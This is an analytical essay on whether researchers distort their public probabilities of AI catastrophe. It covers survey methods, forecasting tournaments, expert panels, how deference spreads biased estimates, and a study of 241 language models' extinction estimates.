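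Randomised response, an older survey method, could measure how many researchers misstate their probabilities in public, without exposing any of them. Each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you publicly stated a probability of catastrophe that you didn't believe?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of that half have done it. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an honest answer or the result of the coin toss. The coin also adds noise, so in this example the organiser needs about six times as many respondents as a direct question would for the same precision.

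In a list experiment, which doesn't use a coin, the organiser gives half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one, and asks each person only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of people. Either method could estimate how many executives and senior researchers understate their fears to the press, as Coxon claims they do, if enough of them took part.

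### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to underpredict the effects of warming, although critics have long accused them of alarmism. They reviewed studies comparing earlier predictions, especially those in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with what had happened since. Several important effects, including the rise in sea level, had turned out worse than the reports projected. Overpredictions were less common. The paper attributed the underprediction to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion, which make a dramatic claim feel unprofessional even when the evidence supports it.

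This bias doesn't require dishonesty, since a scientist may sincerely demand stronger evidence for a frightening result than for a comforting one. The search for a respectable number that Bensinger complained about doesn't require dishonesty either.

However, Brysse and colleagues relied on historical cases and couldn't compare what scientists wrote with what they believed. Some predictions were low for technical reasons. The IPCC's 2007 sea level projections left out possible rapid changes in ice sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet model them well. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but a reader who missed the caveat would have expected too little sea level rise. The same assessment also overstated one risk, wrongly claiming that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035.

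Temperature predictions show no strong bias towards caution. Hausfather and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after they adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. So "least drama" may describe how scientists handle poorly understood dangers, such as collapsing ice sheets, better than it describes climate science in general.

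AI catastrophe is even less well understood than ice sheets, so the same habits might lower researchers' estimates. But climate scientists mostly share one set of professional norms, whereas some AI safety organisations admire people who state alarming conclusions plainly. Climate researchers can also compare their past predictions with thermometer and tide gauge readings to see whether they were too high or too low.

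### Whether speaking out costs credibility

Researchers who adjust their stated estimates to protect their credibility assume that expressing an unusual view or admitting uncertainty would damage it. Experiments with members of the public suggest that the damage is often small.

In *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him, chosen at random. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to endorsing a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They found him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists generally did not differ across the six groups.

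It isn't clear why nuclear power was the exception. Readers may have disliked the policy or found it odd coming from the scientist. Either way, scientists seem to risk less by warning about a danger than by proposing an unpopular remedy. An AI researcher might therefore risk less by giving a 20% probability of catastrophe than by demanding a ban on superintelligence.

Later experiments found larger penalties for taking sides in party politics. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and told some of them that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters' trust in Nature fell sharply, while Biden supporters' hardly changed. For *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg asked Americans to rate invented academics with different political posts on social media.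 Participants trusted the politically neutral academics most, and trusted the others less the more partisan they were. These results don't contradict Kotcher and colleagues, whose scientist never mentioned a party. Americans don't yet divide neatly by party over AI extinction, since both Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders expressed alarm in September 2026. If they start to, researchers who state high probabilities could lose half their audience.

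*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with either a plain figure, a figure with a numerical range, or a figure with a verbal warning that it was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words.

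That favours a researcher who says "somewhere between 5% and 30%" over one who says "it's very hard to know". But van der Bles and colleagues used quantities people had measured, such as a count of migrants. No one has measured the chance of extinction, and readers may be less forgiving of a wide range around a number that already looks like guesswork.

Disagreement between experts seems to do more harm than stating uncertainty as a range or probability. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), found that stating error ranges or probabilities had positive effects or no effect in the experiments they reviewed, while presenting scientists as in conflict tended to have negative effects. The public usually hears about p(doom) as a conflict, with one famous researcher at 1% and another at 90%. If that damages trust, a researcher can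 do little about it by moderating her own number unless many others do the same.

These experiments measured the reactions of the general public, apart from a small group of journalists in the study by Alabrese and colleagues. AI researchers may worry much more about how a hiring committee or a conference reviewer would react. Experimenters could test whether that fear is justified by describing the same invented colleague to machine learning researchers, randomly varying whether her p(doom) is 1%, 10% or 50%, and asking whether they would hire her or trust her technical judgement. They could then ask the researchers how they expected others to answer. If researchers overestimate how harshly their colleagues would react, publishing the results might lead some of them to speak more freely.

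## Effects on calibration within the field

If researchers shade their stated probabilities, they could mislead colleagues as well as the public, because researchers who can't work out the risk themselves rely on each other's numbers. The harm is hard to measure because nobody can properly score a forecast of extinction. Even if humanity survives to 2100, we will learn very little about whose forecast was better. Forecasts of 3% and 0.38% imply survival probabilities of 97% and 99.62%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. Survival would favour a forecast near zero over one of 50% by only two to one, just as a single toss of heads favours a coin being two-headed over it being fair.

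The organiser of a forecasting study can assess forecasters indirectly by scoring them on other questions that have already resolved, checking whether their answers stay consistent when the wording changes, or seeing whether groups with different backgrounds agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and use forecasts, has collected evidence of all three kinds.

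### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could win money for writing persuasive explanations.

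For dates after 2030, the institute also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed measures of this kind for questions that can't be scored in the ordinary way. However, such a score gives participants little reason to report their own forecasts honestly.

Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median forecasts for AI. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

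| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support of this, participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

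Participants offered more mundane explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled that he had waited more than a week for replies from a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames", and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

Participants used usernames, so those whose teammates didn't know who they were had little reputation to protect. The two groups still disagreed by a factor of eight, so differences this large can arise without much pressure to look respectable or brave.

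Selection is a more likely cause of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% versus 19%), and there were only about 30 AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants for its follow-up project because they disagreed, so the gap there was even wider. According to the project's report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

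The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. The median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If people who are better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, the higher estimates deserve less weight. But superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and they beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts.

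A survey after the tournament shows how hard it is to check consistency. Superforecasters who answered it had put extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Hadshar's post describes this as a more than fourfold increase, but the follow-up question, as worded there, did not name AI as the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so the assumption may have changed their minds much less than it seems.

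### Questions that have resolved

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology and too little in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

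The four results are closer to one surprise than four, because one fact, that AI improved faster than expected, explains them all. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-term risk. One reason may be that worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to many of the short-term questions. If two people expect the same benchmark scores in 2024 but disagree about extinction, comparing their forecasts with the actual scores won't reveal who is right about extinction. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

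### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The respondents are 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, along with superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Part of their pay depends on their accuracy, which gives them a reason to be honest on questions that will resolve soon. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that without such an incentive, people may use a survey to express what they want instead of what they believe.

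The panel also seems to have underestimated AI. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) reported that an AI-assisted proof had passed independent checks.

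One such event doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. The forecast also partly reflected the prize rules rather than mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records that many sceptics thought a date of 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became, because the rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award. But the error is in the same direction as the tournament's errors about AI.

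Underestimating AI's progress could also make forecasts of catastrophe too low. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. The median expert said 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Suppose someone accepts both figures, ignores the cases in between, and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 4%. If she had good reason to put rapid progress at 75%, it would be 8%. Misjudging the speed of progress would have halved her estimate, even if she was honest and made no mistake about AI's dangers.

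The groups have moved closer together on a related question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to repeat a forecast from the previous summer, rating AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap in nine months. Seeing the same news may persuade people better than debate does. But the institute also publishes the panel's results, so some members may have moved towards one another's answers.

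### How a distorted number spreads

Shading can spread to honest researchers when they adjust their estimates towards other people's. Suppose every researcher's independent impression is 40%. Two of them publish 25%, as the shading formula predicts if the respectable number is 10% and they dislike sounding odd as much as they dislike misreporting. A third takes these figures at face value, averages them with her own 40%, and publishes 30%. A fourth averages all three published figures with his own 40% and also gets 30%.

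Suppose 100 researchers each put the probability of catastrophe at 40%, but the first two to publish shade their figures down to 25%. If everyone after them publishes the average of their own estimate and all the figures already published, the other 98 will publish 30%. The field's average published estimate would then fall by about ten percentage points, compared with 0.3 points if nobody had deferred.

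The fourth researcher mistakenly counts the two 25s twice, once directly and once as part of the third researcher's 30%. Each of these shaded figures therefore gets a third of the weight in his answer, while his own reasoning gets a quarter and the third researcher's gets a twelfth. If he had known that her own reasoning led to 40%, he could have averaged 25, 25, 40 and 40 to get 32.5%.

Four experts all say between 25% and 30%, but their agreement comes from copying. None of them reached a figure below 40% by reasoning about AI. An outsider who sees their figures will naturally conclude that they examined the question separately and confirmed one another's answers.

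Exaggeration spreads when researchers average their own estimates with those already published. If everyone's independent estimate is 10% but the first two to publish are campaigners who say 25%, the third researcher averages 10, 25 and 25 and publishes 20%. Everyone who follows the same method after that also publishes 20%, so the field's stated probability ends up about twice what its members' own reasoning supports.

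In this example, the people who publish first have the most influence, so it would matter whether Bensinger was right that optimists tend to publish before pessimists. If one early estimate is too low and another is too high, their errors partly cancel.

Real researchers don't average numbers so mechanically. The tournament suggests that people with firm opinions hardly defer at all, since few changed their minds after four months of reading opponents' arguments. But Hinton's adjustment shows that even an eminent researcher may defer a lot. The tournament's participants could also copy earlier forecasts, because its background material on AI listed seven, four of which were 5%.

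### When deference makes people more accurate

Deference also corrects mistakes. A researcher who reaches 90% because of a reasoning error should reconsider if a hundred capable colleagues say 10%. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, by about one standard deviation. Murphy and colleagues note that the usual explanation for this "wisdom of the crowd" assumes that judgements are independent and unbiased.

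Averaging researchers' estimates can help even when those assumptions are false. Suppose each researcher's impression typically misses the best reading of the evidence by 20 points, in a random direction. The average of four such impressions typically misses by 10, because the errors partly cancel. Now suppose shading also lowers every published figure by 10 points. The average of four then misses by about 14, so a researcher would still do better to trust her colleagues' shaded figures than to rely only on her own impression, which misses by 20.

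She would probably become overconfident, though. With a hundred colleagues, the random errors shrink to about 2 points, but the 10 points of shading remain. If she assumed that all hundred were honest and independent, she would think the average was accurate to within a couple of points when it was off by about ten. Adding more colleagues would increase her confidence without reducing the bias.

Deference also requires knowing what other people think. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's most worried participants overestimated others' long-term forecasts of AI risk. Suppose a researcher at 40% wants to split the difference with her colleagues. If she thinks they average 30% when they actually average 10%, she will end up at 35% instead of 25%. Publishing anonymous survey results would help her even if nobody were shading their public estimates.

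A researcher who replaces her own 40% estimate of AI catastrophe with the consensus figure may become more accurate, but if she publishes only that figure, her colleagues lose a piece of independent evidence.

### What 241 language models add

Language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots, provide an extreme example of estimates that agree without being independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's undated extinction question. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

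The models' 241 answers are not equivalent to 241 new expert opinions, because developers train their models on overlapping collections of human writing, which may well include ESPAI's results and famous researchers' estimates, and then train them further to give acceptable answers. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and notes that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.5, the 241 answers together would contain about as much information as two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would contain about as much as ten.

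The study therefore reveals very little about what researchers believe. The models' 10% matches neither the median nor the mean of the researchers' answers, and the narrow range doesn't reflect how much people disagree. If researchers distort their public estimates, the models were trained on the distorted figures. The training data would also overrepresent worried people if they write more about AI risk than unworried people do. Nobody could tell from a model's answer which of these had influenced it.

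Two of Kauk's findings are harder to interpret. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to ability, so more capable models may estimate the risk more accurately, or they may just have absorbed more of what worried people write. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. He also used only one English prompt, and different wording might have changed the models' answers as it changed the researchers'.

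The models could also add to double counting. A researcher who asks three chatbots for a second opinion and gets "about 10%" from each may take this as confirmation, when all three are repeating numbers that she and her colleagues published.

### Better ways to report a probability

The most direct remedy for double counting is to publish both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, as Aird recommends. In the field of a hundred, the 98 honest people would then publish 40% beside whatever figure they reached after deferring. Even if the first two people still shaded their independent impressions, the average of those impressions would be 39.7%, an error of 0.3 points instead of ten. In practice the error would be larger, because people find it hard to keep the two views apart.

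Researchers should also state the outcome, the date and any condition, or colleagues will average answers to different questions. Even professional forecasters get this wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that rapid progress best described the world. An expert would answer 23% whether they were certain of that share or only thought it the best guess. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, but anyone who had already adjusted their own forecast towards the original 23% had relied on a probability that the experts never gave.

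Organisers can stop new copying by collecting anonymous answers before any discussion. In the example, all four researchers would write 40%, including the two who shade their answers in public, if they trusted the promise of anonymity. The organisers could then let the researchers talk, ask them again and publish both rounds, so readers could see how much the discussion changed the answers. They could also add truth-telling incentives of the kind Prelec devised. Anonymity needn't last through the discussion. The participant who felt no connection with his teammates' usernames thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

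Recording people's reasons along with their probabilities makes copying easier to spot. If five people say 10% and all cite the same survey, a reader can count that survey once. Reasons also show when people have answered different questions, as the comments about the Millennium Prize rules did. But explanations take time to write. LEAP's participants wrote 1.7 million words of them for its first three surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

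Written reasons don't guarantee honesty, because a researcher can copy a number and then think of arguments for it. Organisers could check for copying more easily by asking respondents which published estimates they remember seeing and whether those changed their answer. They could then compare people who had seen the well-known figures with people who hadn't, though the two groups would probably differ in other ways. A cleaner test would be to show a random half of respondents the previous survey's median before asking the question, and measure how far it moved their answers.
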